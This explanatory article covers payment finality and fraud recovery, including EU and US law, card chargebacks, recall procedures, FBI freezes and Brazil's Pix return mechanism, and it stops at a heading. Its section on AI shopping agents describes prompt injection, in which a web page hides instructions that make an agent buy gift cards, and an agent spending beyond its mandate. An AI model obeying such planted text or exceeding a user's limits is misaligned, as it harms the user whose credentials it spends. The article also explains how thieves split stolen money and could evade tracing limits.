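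ISDA (2026), the trade association for derivatives firms, welcomed the regulation in comments published two days earlier, but called the conditions for operators onerous. If several firms run a system together, each could have to pay for an entire loss. ISDA wants more proportionate conditions, and its objection has some force, because few banks would join a consortium on those terms. For fraud victims, though, an identifiable operator with legal duties is one of the more useful things the proposal would bring to blockchain payments. ISDA also wants stronger protection for systems outside the EU and recognition of the stablecoins they use, including those that do not qualify as electronic money in the EU. The Dutch Banking Association's *Position Paper Settlement Finality Regulation (SFR)* (2026) supports the aim of greater certainty but calls the proposal needlessly complex.

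The proposal is still some way from becoming law, because Parliament and finance ministers must agree on a final text. Parliament's economic committee published draft reports on the wider package in June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament ECON Committee publishes draft reports on MISP package* (2026). By mid-August, committee members had proposed amendments 34 to 142 to Giovanni Crosetto's draft report on the finality text. Finance ministers agreed the key elements of their negotiating position on the package on 9 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). The 1998 directive applies until the new text takes effect. Existing systems would then have five years to be designated again, according to the law firm Clifford Chance.

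### When an American wire can be cancelled

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs most wire transfers by businesses. Its rules on cancelling a payment depend on whether a bank has accepted the payment order. The sender's bank accepts an order by carrying it out. The recipient's bank accepts no later than when it pays the recipient or receives final settlement, whichever comes first. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, settlement arrives with the order, so the recipient's bank accepts almost immediately.

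Under section 4A-211, a sender can cancel an order if the bank receives the notice in time to act on it before acceptance. After acceptance, the sender needs the bank's agreement unless the payment system's rules provide otherwise. Suppose a company wires $2 million at 10 a.m. to a supplier's "new account" and learns at 10.30 that a fraudster supplied the details. Cancellation then requires the company's bank to agree and the recipient's bank to cancel too. Even then, the order must have been unauthorised or have resulted from a mistake that led to a duplicate payment, an excessive amount, or a payment to someone not entitled to the money.

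The company can argue for cancelling the payment because the fraudster was not entitled to the money, but the recipient's bank can still refuse. If the bank agrees, it may recover the money from the fraudster under the ordinary law of mistake, though that right is of little use once the account is empty. By default, whoever asks for the cancellation must cover the bank's resulting losses and legal costs, and banks often write this obligation into a hold-harmless letter.

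Under Sections 4A-202 and 4A-203, the bank bears the loss by default when a thief makes a payment. The loss passes to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as one-time codes, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The customer can pass the loss back by proving that the thief was not someone it had trusted with its payments and did not get access or information from a source the customer controlled. Whether the customer was careless makes no difference. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades a company's bookkeeper to read out a code, the company will normally bear the loss because the code came from a source it controlled.

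### The same fraud on a consumer's account

A consumer who reads out the same code is much better protected. Regulation E, the federal rule under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else makes without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. Under the official commentary, this includes transfers by a thief who obtained the code from the consumer through fraud.

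A consumer who reports the loss of a card or code within two business days of learning about it is liable for at most $50. Reporting later raises the limit to $500. Someone who doesn't report fraud within 60 days of a statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after that deadline. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally returns the disputed money.

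| What happened | Consumer's account under Regulation E | Business account under Article 4A |
|---|---|---|
| A thief obtains a code from the account holder and makes the payment | The bank bears the loss, apart from the consumer's limited share | The customer bears it, if the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure |
| A thief breaks into the bank's own systems and makes the payment | The bank | The bank |
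| A fraudster persuades the account holder to make the payment | The consumer | The customer |

The bottom row shows the gap that APP fraud exploits, which is the same for both kinds of customer. Some lawmakers have begun to close it for consumers. The EU's Payment Services Regulation, for example, gives some victims of fraudsters who pose as their bank a right to a refund. None of these outcomes depends on reversing a payment between banks. When an American bank refunds a customer under Regulation E, it uses its own money and then tries to recover what it can.

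Regulation E excludes transfers through Fedwire and similar systems. In January 2025, however, a federal judge in New York allowed the state's attorney general to pursue a claim against Citibank on the theory that the exclusion does not cover the step of an online wire in which the bank debits the consumer's account. Consumer law would then apply to that debit, even though Article 4A governs the wire that follows. If higher courts accept this theory, banks could have to refund consumers for fraudulent wires even though the wires themselves stayed final.

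### Getting a final payment back in court

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Because of an error in using its software, it sent nearly $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan three years early. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it had no notice of the mistake.

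A trial judge ruled for the lenders in 2021, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. It held that the facts should have prompted the lenders to ask questions, and that the rule did not apply to a loan that was not yet due. Citibank became entitled to the money although its wires had been final for two years. The court did not have to cancel the wires, because a judgment against the recipients was enough.

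The Commission's proposal preserves this distinction. Recital 15 allows claims to recover a payment, expressly including cases of fraud, as long as they don't unwind netting or revoke the order in the system. In the three-bank example, if a fraudster had tricked someone into sending £1 million of Alder's £100 million, the victim could still sue the owner of the mule account at Birch. Finality protects Birch, which relied on the payment, but does not entitle the mule to keep the money.

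Citibank had the advantage, which fraud victims rarely have, of suing well-known investment firms.

### Who owns a stolen token

Albert Tan's July 2026 article *Final, but Not Yours* makes the corresponding argument for digital assets. He proposes that courts treat a blockchain confirmation as proof that certain data entered the chain at a certain place in the sequence, subject to the risk that the chain reorganises. The time recorded on a block is only approximate. A confirmation would not prove that the owner authorised the transfer, or who owns the token now.

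The cases he relies on support the distinction. In *ByBit v Ho Kai Xin*, a payroll worker sent herself about 4.2 million dollar-pegged stablecoins. The Singapore High Court ruled in 2023 that the tokens were property and that she held them on trust for ByBit, the exchange they came from. No one disputed that the blockchain had recorded the transfers correctly. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 now confirms that digital assets can be property.

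Owners still struggle to recover their money. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, a 2024 English case, a fraud victim sued a Thai exchange that he believed had received some of his stablecoins. He lost because he could not prove that his tokens had reached the account in question, even though every transfer on the blockchain was public. Exchanges pool their customers' assets, and the experts disagreed about how to trace through the pool. Tan argues that irreversibility harms small claimants most, because exchanges have the records that identify their customers and can pay for experts. The English *Tulip Trading* litigation raised the further question of whether a blockchain's developers must help a true owner.

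Tan recommends that commercial parties agree on who bears the remaining risk, choosing a firm that signs the transfers, knows who the customer is or could buy insurance. This is sensible for an exchange and its clients, who can put the agreement in their contract. It is less helpful to someone whose tokens end up at an exchange they have never dealt with.

### Where finality and remedies do collide

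So far, finality between banks has left customers' claims intact, because a bank can refund its customer, or a payer can sue the recipient, without changing what the banks owe each other. This separation breaks down in several situations.

A victim can still lose recovered money if their bank becomes insolvent. Suppose Birch finds the victim's £1 million still in the mule account and sends it back to Alder at 1.30 p.m. The return is itself a payment, so finality law prevents it from being reversed when Alder fails half an hour later. The victim then has a claim against a failed bank, and deposit insurance may cover only part of it.

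Courts have also relied on the need for finality in deciding who keeps a mistaken payment. In *Banque Worms v BankAmerica* (1991), a bank had wired about $2 million to a customer's creditor after the customer cancelled the order. New York's highest court applied discharge for value and let the creditor keep the money, partly because businesses need to know that the payments they receive are final. The Revlon lenders lost partly because their loans were not yet due when they were paid, unlike the debt in *Banque Worms*.

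Article 4A limits what a victim can claim from the banks. Under section 4A-207, the recipient's bank may rely on the account number in an order even if the name belongs to someone else, unless it knows about the mismatch. The official comments discourage courts from using general legal principles to create duties inconsistent with the article. A company that pays a fake supplier may therefore have no negligence claim against a bank that never compared the name and the number. The account-number rule dates from the late 1980s and suits automated processing, but checks like Confirmation of Payee have since made the comparison easy.

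In American states that have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a 2022 addition on digital assets, a buyer who takes control of a token for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's claim, owns it free of that claim. If a thief sells a stolen token to such a buyer, the victim no longer owns it and has a claim only against the thief and to whatever the thief received for it.

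A payment system's own rules can also make a reversal unlawful. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore exchange Quoine caused its software to sell a trader bitcoin at a rate about 250 times better for the trader than the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that this broke its contract, because its terms described completed trades as irreversible, even though the prices were absurd. An operator that wants to undo fraudulent payments has to reserve that power in its rules beforehand.

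Reserving the power to reverse payments may conflict with the proposed EU regulation. It requires a system to identify a moment after which nobody can revoke an order, taking account of when its processing can no longer be reversed. A blockchain whose governance council can roll back the record would probably have difficulty meeting this requirement. Compliance would be easier if the council could only order a new transfer in the opposite direction, because the original payment would remain final. Designers who want both legal finality and a way to return stolen money should therefore build the return as a separate payment, with its own rules on who may order it.

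## Judging payer reversal from card chargebacks

Card networks have handled chargebacks for decades, leaving the original sale in the ledger and returning the money through a second entry. Cards therefore provide the longest record of how payers use the power to reverse payments, including how often they abuse it.

### From complaint to arbitration

Suppose the buyer paid for the £400 bicycle by card and it never came. The buyer complains to the bank that issued the card, often through its app. Many American banks first show the customer more details of the purchase to help them recognise it. A bank may write off a small claim because investigating it would cost more. Among the banks surveyed for Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025), the average write-off was $17.90.

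If neither happens, the bank files a chargeback under a reason code, which determines what each side has to prove. Visa uses code 10.4 for fraud in a sale without the physical card, 13.1 for goods that never arrived, and 13.3 for goods that were faulty or not as described. Proof of delivery rebuts a 13.1 claim, but it is weaker against 10.4, where the dispute is over who placed the order.

Visa generally allows 120 days for a chargeback claim. For undelivered goods, the 120 days start on the date the goods should have arrived, up to a limit of 540 days after the payment. A card payment can therefore stay reversible for months after the shop has spent the money.

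The buyer often gets a provisional credit, which the bank can take back if the shop wins the dispute. British law generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion.

Meanwhile the network takes the £400 from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop has a few weeks to accept the loss or contest it with evidence such as a delivery record, a signature or an internet address that matches the customer's. If the cardholder's bank rejects the evidence, the case can go to the network for arbitration. The loser typically pays several hundred dollars in fees, so few people would take a dispute over a £400 bicycle that far.

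The cardholder's bank therefore makes the final decision in most cases. According to McKenzie, entry-level staff make almost all the decisions that matter, similar cases get very different results at different banks, and issuers of premium cards side with their customers more often. Issuers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. In Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a study that Mastercard sponsored, 76% of card issuers saw customers use their cards more after winning a non-fraud dispute.

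### When the shop has gone bust

A fake shop that vanishes leaves its bank with the £400 loss, but an honest business that fails can cost its bank far more. Suppose a travel agent takes £200,000 a month in card payments for holidays that start, on average, four months later. At any time, customers have paid about £800,000 for holidays they haven't yet taken. If the agent fails, its bank may have to refund nearly all of that money.

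If a merchant might be unable to cover its chargebacks, banks protect themselves by holding back part of its takings, paying out later, or refusing to serve it. Reversibility therefore burdens honest sellers even if no customer ever disputes a payment, and the burden is heaviest for new businesses that take payment far in advance.

British buyers who use a credit card can also claim against the lender. For items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the lender jointly liable when a seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. This is a legal right, whereas a chargeback depends on the card network's rules.

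### How authentication moves the loss

When a thief buys something online with stolen card details, the shop normally bears the loss. The shop can usually shift it to the cardholder's bank by using 3-D Secure, a system that asks the buyer to confirm the purchase with that bank, for example through an app or a one-time code. If the bank approves the buyer, it generally can't charge the sale back as fraud, though the cardholder can still claim that the goods never came.

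This gives shops a reason to check who is paying. European law also requires at least two independent proofs of identity for many payments, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require these checks, than for domestic payments. Some of that gap probably reflects the greater risk of buying from distant sellers.

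Thieves have adapted by talking cardholders into revealing their one-time codes, which they use to buy goods or add the card to a digital wallet, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Cases of remote purchase fraud on British cards rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. When a thief uses a stolen code to approve a sale, the shop has carried out the required check, so the bank usually pays.

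### Visa's penalties for disputed merchants

Card networks also penalise merchants whose customers dispute too many payments. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for sales made without the physical card:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled sales

Since 1 April 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in Europe, the United States, Canada or Asia-Pacific as excessive when its fraud reports and disputes in a month number at least 1,500 and reach 1.5% of its transactions, down from 2.2%. The merchant's bank faces stricter limits across all its merchants, with a warning level at 0.5% and an excessive level at 0.7%. A bank may therefore drop a merchant well before it reaches its own limit. Excessive merchants pay $8 for each dispute or fraud report, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a notice from the payment processor Checkout.com.

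A disputed sale can count twice, as a fraud report and as a dispute. Suppose a shop has 100,000 online sales a month and 800 customers say they didn't make the purchase. If their banks report and dispute every one, the ratio is 1.6% and the fees are $12,800. The ratio doesn't show whether thieves used the customers' cards or the customers lied. At this shop, 750 false claims would be enough to reach the limit.

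Visa penalizes merchants whose disputes exceed a limit, but it doesn't count disputes they settle beforehand through approved services. Visa's subsidiary Verifi sells such services, so Visa profits from helping merchants avoid its penalties. The Paypers points out that merchants who settle through alerts give up the chance to contest the claim. A merchant close to the limit may therefore find it cheaper to refund customers it suspects of lying than to contest their claims.

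### Counting chargebacks and who wins them

Most chargeback statistics come from companies, including Mastercard, Visa and Chargebacks911, that sell dispute services and benefit when the problem looks large. The research firm Datos Insights, working with Mastercard, forecast 261 million chargebacks worth $33.79 billion worldwide in 2025. An updated forecast in Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) gives 286 million worth $36.9 billion for 2026. Both forecasts imply an average of about $129 per chargeback, but merchants in the four countries surveyed reported averages between $82 in Britain and $110 in the United States. The totals are better treated as rough estimates.

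The Datos research also followed American disputes to their end. Out of every 1,000, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Ended before a chargeback, through a reminder, a merchant's refund or a bank write-off | 264 |
| Became a chargeback that the merchant did not contest | 337 |
| Contested, and the cardholder's bank won | 299 |
| Contested, and the merchant won | 81 |
| Went to arbitration or the stage just before it | 19 |

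On these figures, merchants win about 20% of the chargebacks they contest. But American merchants in the same study said they won 54%. Chargebacks911 puts the average at 44.6%, according to Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026), a vendor's compilation. The banks and merchants surveyed weren't handling the same cases, and each side may count a win differently. Escalent reports that consumers get the outcome they want in nine out of ten disputes, which fits the banks' figures better. Merchants presumably contest the cases they think they can win, so even the rate they report would not apply to the chargebacks they don't contest.

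### Why nobody knows how much first-party fraud there is

Estimates of first-party fraud define it differently and measure it as a share of different totals. In the Mastercard study, merchants attributed about 21% of their chargebacks to it, and banks about 13%. Redo cites a Juniper Research forecast of 22% for 2026. Merchant Risk Council and Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) gives 17%, but only as a share of fraudulent disputes. If 45% of chargebacks are fraudulent, as merchants told Mastercard, that 17% is less than 8% of all chargebacks, and the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest.

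The main difficulty is that first-party fraud depends on what the customer knew. Someone who lies, someone who forgot a subscription and a parent whose child bought game credits may all tell the bank that they don't recognise a payment. In the newer Mastercard research, 48% of consumers said they had disputed a legitimate charge by mistake. Escalent counts such mistakes as "friendly fraud", the industry's usual term, although a mistake isn't fraud.

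Banks also have little reason to find out. Escalent found that 20% of card issuers don't track how many payments each customer disputes, and two thirds of those said they didn't want to inconvenience customers. Some banks label a dispute as fraud when no other category fits, which may partly explain why banks call 72% of disputes fraudulent while merchants call 45% fraudulent. TechRadar's *Businesses globally are set to lose $15 billion in 2025* (2025) presents that sum as losses to lying customers, but 45% of $33.79 billion is $15.2 billion, and that share includes purchases by thieves.

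The trend is also unclear. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 64% of merchants said first-party fraud had risen over the past year, but only 38% of the council's own members did. Chargebacks911's *The 2026 Chargeback Field Report is Here* (2026) reports that 83% of large merchants saw a rise over three years. Yet the Merchant Risk Council's estimate of first-party fraud's share of fraudulent disputes fell from 20% to 17%, possibly because the survey included more European merchants, since the North American figure was 21%.

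### What a false claim costs the seller

Suppose a shop makes 5% on each sale after all its costs, and a customer falsely claims that a £100 item never arrived. The shop returns the £100 and doesn't get the item back, so it loses the £95 it spent on the sale. Each £100 sale earns £5, so the shop needs 95 ÷ 5 = 19 more sales to recover the loss, and a twentieth to earn the profit it would have made from an honest customer. If its bank also charges a £15 fee, it needs 22 sales to recover the loss.

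That calculation assumes that all the shop's costs rise with each sale. If £30 of the £95 goes on rent and salaries that the shop would pay anyway, the false claim costs it £65 and each extra sale contributes £35. Two more sales would then cover the loss. An online seller with few fixed costs will need closer to 19 extra sales, and a shop with a high rent closer to two.

Contesting the claim costs money too. It pays only if

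p × V > c

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the value of the sale and *c* the cost of preparing the case. If a case takes $40 of staff time, a merchant with a 50% chance should contest claims above $80. With the 20% chance that the banks' figures imply, the threshold is $200, well above the average American chargeback of $110. A customer who makes small false claims can therefore expect most of them to go uncontested. Escalent's merchants reported spending $128 on the average chargeback, of which $46 went to outside firms, before counting the lost goods.

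### Comparing card fraud with transfer fraud

UK Finance reports that unauthorised fraud on British cards came to £594.9 million in 2025, including £423.5 million from remote purchases. Banks refunded almost all of the 3.78 million cases, which averaged £158. APP fraud cost £576.4 million in only 248,070 cases, an average of about £2,300. British banks must now refund many APP fraud victims too, but under separate rules that don't reverse the payment.

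The card total can't be used to tell who finally paid, because it includes money that banks later recovered. One scheme that UK Finance describes can leave the loss with an honest shop. A criminal advertises discounted goods on social media, keeps the customer's money, and uses someone else's stolen card to order the goods from a real shop, which sends them to the customer. When the real cardholder complains, the shop may face a chargeback even though it delivered the order correctly.

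The EBA and ECB provide the best comparison between cards and transfers, using data for 2024 from across the European Economic Area.

| | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud as a share of payment value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Value of fraudulent payments | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Share of losses borne by users | 38% | About 85% |

Card users bear a smaller share of fraud losses than transfer users, but card fraud is about 33 times as common by value. Even after refunds, card users lost roughly €13 per €100,000 spent, compared with about €1 for transfer users. Much of this difference comes from the large business payments in the transfer figures. By number of payments, the gap was about fivefold in the second half of 2024.

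Reversibility does not explain the whole difference between 38% and 85%. Card thieves mostly make the payment themselves, which gives the victim a legal right to a refund, whereas more than half of transfer fraud by value involves manipulating the payer. Card users' share of losses also varies widely between countries, although the same networks operate in all of them. Users bore more than 70% in countries such as Hungary and Lithuania, while Irish payment providers bore over 80%. The EBA and ECB suggest that this is partly because countries interpret authorisation and gross negligence differently. Copying the chargeback process without clear refund rights may therefore leave users bearing most of the losses.

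### Fabricated photographs and automated claims

A chargeback or refund often depends on evidence from someone the seller has never met. In a case Wired reported in December 2025, a buyer of live crabs in China sent the seller videos in which most of the crabs appeared to be dead. The seller noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between videos. Police concluded that the buyer had fabricated the videos and detained the buyer for eight days.

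Sellers can fabricate evidence too. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Airbnb host in New York had claimed more than £12,000 from a guest, using photographs of a damaged table. The guest said the photographs had been manipulated. Airbnb told the guest to pay several thousand pounds, then reversed its decision after the newspaper asked about the case. In both cases, the manipulation was noticeable because the images didn't match one another. Victims may never detect better fakes, so published cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 30% of merchants who saw first-party fraud rising blamed new tools and tactics, including customers' use of AI to misrepresent delivered items, but the survey didn't measure AI's share.

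Automating claims may matter as much as the quality of the fakes. American banks that let customers file disputes online received 30% to 40% more of them, according to Mastercard. Software that prepares the whole claim would make filing easier still. Honest customers will use the same software, so a seller can't treat a machine-written complaint as a sign of fraud.

Sellers do better to check records that the claimant doesn't control.

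| Claim | What the claimant can fabricate | What the seller can check |
|---|---|---|
| I never bought this | A convincing account of card theft | Earlier purchases from the same device and address |
| It never arrived | A photograph of an empty doorstep | The courier's location and delivery records |
| It arrived broken | Photographs or video of the damage | The item, if the customer has to send it back |
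| I already returned it | A postal receipt | The courier's scans and the parcel's weight |

Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, a merchant can answer a claim of card theft by showing two earlier purchases on the same card, at least 120 days old, that the customer never disputed and that share details such as a device or internet address. Mastercard has begun extending a similar programme, First-Party Trust, beyond the United States. Neither programme helps against a first-time customer or a fake photograph of a broken item. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, the share of merchants using item and product information as evidence rose from 56% to 64%, while fewer used device and account details, which are harder for a dishonest customer to explain away.

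Requiring customers to return the item is the strongest defence against false damage claims, but it isn't worthwhile for a £10 mug that costs £5 to send back. Cheap goods that sellers refund based on a photograph are therefore the most likely target for automated claims. A seller can limit its losses by counting claims per customer, address and device, and asking for the item back after the second or third claim.

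### When an AI agent makes the payment

Some shoppers now let AI agents browse and buy on their behalf. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, 19% of merchants had a plan and the technology to accept payments from these agents, and 63% were exploring or building it. If someone misleads an agent, the chargeback system needs a way to determine whether the user authorised the payment.

Suppose the buyer tells an agent to find a bicycle for under £400, and the agent pays £380 to the fake shop. The payment looks authorised because the buyer consented to a purchase of this kind, much as it would if the buyer had paid the shop directly. The buyer can still dispute it because the bicycle never arrived, and that claim doesn't depend on whether the buyer or the agent paid.

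If the agent spends £600, it has exceeded its instructions, so the buyer has a stronger argument that the payment was unauthorised. The hardest case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. If those instructions make the agent buy £380 of gift cards, the buyer never wanted the purchase, but the agent used credentials the buyer gave it. The gift cards also arrive, so a claim for missing goods would fail.

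Existing law doesn't settle who pays when a hijacked AI agent makes a payment. The British regulations treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, but leave the form of consent to the payer's agreement with the provider. In the United States, Regulation E doesn't protect consumers from transfers made by someone they gave their card or code to, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It's unclear whether a court would treat software as such a person, and the answer could decide who bears the loss.

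Technical protocols have focused on recording what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, has users sign digital mandates. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while a user who will be away signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price. The card network and the bank receive a separate record that an agent took part. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published a month later, lets agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious program.

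These records would help in the £600 case, because anyone could compare the payment with the signed limit. They would help less with the gift cards if the mandate allowed any shopping up to £400. As first published, both protocols left liability to the networks' dispute rules. A system that accepts agents should therefore require mandates that name the type of goods as well as the price. Its rules should also state in advance whether the user, the agent's provider or the merchant bears the loss when an agent goes outside its mandate.

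## Recalling and freezing money after it has moved

Wires and instant transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback. The victim has to rely on a recall, which is a request to the recipient's bank to freeze the money and send it back. A recall can return only what the thief has not yet moved.

### The steps of a recall, and who can refuse

The company that wired $2 million at 10 a.m. to a supplier's "new account" and discovered the fraud at 10.30 should call its own bank at once, ask for a recall, and file a complaint with the FBI. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a one-page guide, stresses that the complaint must include the banking details, because the FBI needs them to find the account. Banks differ in how much they will help, so a company should ask its bank what it would do before a fraud happens.

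The company's bank then contacts the receiving bank, identifies the wire and asks for the money. American law doesn't oblige it to try.

The receiving bank will usually want a hold-harmless letter from the company's bank before it returns any money, because its customer might be a genuine supplier who could sue it for taking money out of the account. The company's bank may decline to sign if the company could not cover $2 million, and the receiving bank may decline to act without a signed letter.

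The receiving bank also decides whether to freeze the money. It can block whatever is left in the account while it investigates, or refuse if the evidence looks weak. An FBI request carries more weight than a customer's, but the bank doesn't have to comply. In August 2025, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their attorneys. They reported it to their bank, and the attorneys separately tried to reach the receiving bank, without success. After the FBI asked, the receiving bank confirmed that it had the full amount on hold.

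The last step is for the receiving bank to return the money. It may refuse if the account holder objects or if several victims claim the same balance, and it may wait for a court to decide. Criminals also target victims stuck at this stage, offering to recover the money for a fee.

Recalls of instant transfers follow much the same steps unless the system's rules set different ones. But the thief has a longer head start, especially on a Sunday night, when the fraud desk may have few staff.

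### What the FBI's 61% measures

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, sends freeze requests to contacts at receiving banks through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. These are its results for 2025. The international losses are the published total minus the domestic figure.

| Cases | Number | Amount stolen | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
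| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1.16 billion | $679 million | 58% |

A typical victim is unlikely to get 58% back, because the FBI starts the process only if a case meets its criteria, and it started it for fewer than 0.4% of the complaints it received. The average loss in those cases was about $298,000, compared with $20,700 across all complaints. Victims aged 60 or over did somewhat worse, with about half of their $65 million frozen.

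Frozen money can also take a long time to reach the victim. In March 2025 an older homebuyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, which the bank froze at the FBI's request. The account had also received wires from other victims. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The first victim's report protected this money, because the earlier freeze led the receiving bank to question the wire, and the sending bank was then able to issue a recall. Federal prosecutors still had to file a forfeiture suit to recover stolen funds.

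The $679 million frozen is about 3% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing that year. Over half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank often cannot recall. Leaving out the cryptocurrency losses raises the share to about 7%. Business email compromise suits a recall better than most frauds, because the victim is usually a company that paid by bank transfer. But even if every frozen dollar had come from that crime, the FBI would have frozen only 22% of the $3 billion that its victims reported losing.

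### Why thieves split the money

A mule account may belong to someone who knowingly rents it out, to a fictitious person created with forged documents, or to another victim. In the Missouri case, the account owner had fallen for an overpayment scam, and the fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

A recall applies to one payment and one receiving account. Suppose a thief receives £10,000, splits it equally between five accounts, splits each share between five more, and then repeats this once. The money has now passed through 156 accounts (1 + 5 + 25 + 125), and each of the last 125 holds £80. The first bank will correctly reply to the recall that its customer's account is empty.

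Tracing the money takes longer than moving it. Each bank can see only where its own customers sent their share, so an investigator can't question the third layer of banks until the second has replied. If every bank takes an hour, it takes three hours to learn where the £80 payments went, while a script can make all the transfers in about a minute. The FBI now asks for freezes on "second hop" accounts as well, if it has their details when the process starts.

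Splitting the money has a drawback for the thief, because each mule account becomes less useful once banks share its details. But thieves seem to have plenty of these accounts. Indian banks have shared details of 2.47 million suspected mule accounts through a registry launched in 2024, according to ThePrint. In Britain, receiving banks now pay part of many victims' refunds, which gives them a reason to look for mules among their own customers.

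### How Brazil follows the money

Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, carried almost 80 billion payments in 2025. Since 2021 its rules have included a return procedure, the Mecanismo Especial de Devolução, which in 2025 recovered an average of 9.3% of the money that customers contested. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), a presentation to payment providers, recovery was low because the procedure could freeze only the first account that received the money, and thieves emptied that account quickly.

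The 9.3% figure is probably a better guide than the FBI's 61% to what an ordinary victim of instant payment fraud can expect from a recall, because it covers every contested payment, not just selected cases. It may slightly understate recovery from thieves, because some of the contested payments will have been legitimate.

In the new version, the victim's provider opens a case in a directory run by the central bank. The directory traces transfers outward from the original payment, and an algorithm picks those most likely to have carried the stolen money. The directory then notifies the providers that received them, which must block the money before investigating. Each has up to seven days to accept or reject the notice. The victim's provider then has 72 hours to start the return, and the directory sends return requests to one provider after another until the victim has the full amount.

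The central bank illustrated this with a $1,000 fraud. The first request reached an empty account, which would have ended the case under the old procedure. The second recovered $200, the third nothing and the fourth $50. The fifth reached an account with $800 blocked, but recovered only the $750 still owed.

Providers can still reject a fraud notice. The directory requests returns only along an unbroken chain of confirmed fraud, so a rejection in the middle excludes the accounts further along, even those whose own providers have accepted that they were used for fraud. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026) makes clear that this rule also protects honest sellers. A thief can therefore end the trail by buying phones at a genuine shop, and phones are easy to resell.

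The trace also has limits on the smallest transfer it follows, the number of transfers and hops, and the time between money entering an account and leaving it. A thief who learned those limits could send smaller sums, wait longer, or add another layer of mules. The payer's provider can run further traces with different settings, so thieves can't fully predict the limits. The central bank also had to make banks report Pix transfers between two of their own customers, because thieves could otherwise have easily used them to hide a hop.

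It is too early to say how much this has helped. Providers have had to use the new procedure since 2 February 2026, but at first it covered only the original payment. The central bank confirmed in August that tracing through later accounts had begun on 11 May (Jornal de Brasília, *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0*, 2026). In February, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that returns would take up to 11 days and cited a forecast that successful frauds would fall by as much as 40%. In March, the central bank was still drawing up its measures of effectiveness (Banco Central do Brasil, *Fórum Pix*, 2026).

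### What India means by money "saved"

India has a national helpline and an online reporting system, launched in 2021, that passes reports of fraud to banks and police so that they can stop the money. By the end of 2025 it had saved ₹82 billion, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025*, gives reported losses of ₹225 billion. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.)

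India appears to recover about 16% of stolen money, based on ₹82 billion recovered over more than four years and the ₹520 billion in losses over five years reported in Governance Now's *India lost Rs 52,000 crore to cyber fraud in five years*. Dividing the ₹82 billion by the ₹225 billion lost in 2025 alone gives 36%, which is too high because the recoveries cover a much longer period than the losses.

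According to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, the system had saved a total of ₹44 billion by March 2025. This implies that it saved about ₹38 billion over the rest of the year. That is 17% of the losses for all of 2025, or 21% of the losses from that point on if losses were spread evenly over the year.

| Programme | Amount stopped or returned | Compared with | Share |
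|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | $679 million frozen | Losses in the cases it took on | 58% |
| FBI, 2025 | $679 million frozen | All losses reported to it | 3% |
| Pix, 2025 | Money returned to payers | All money contested | 9.3% |
| India, 2021–2025 | ₹82 billion saved | Losses over about five years | 16% |

"Saved" appears to mean that the money did not reach the fraudsters, and victims may still be waiting for it. The Reserve Bank of India keeps no figures on the sums that banks froze, recovered and refunded, according to TaxGuru. Some victims do get a full refund. Deccan Herald describes one in Bengaluru who lost ₹21.6 million in November 2025 and reported it promptly, though newspapers are most likely to report successes like this.

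### How much an hour costs

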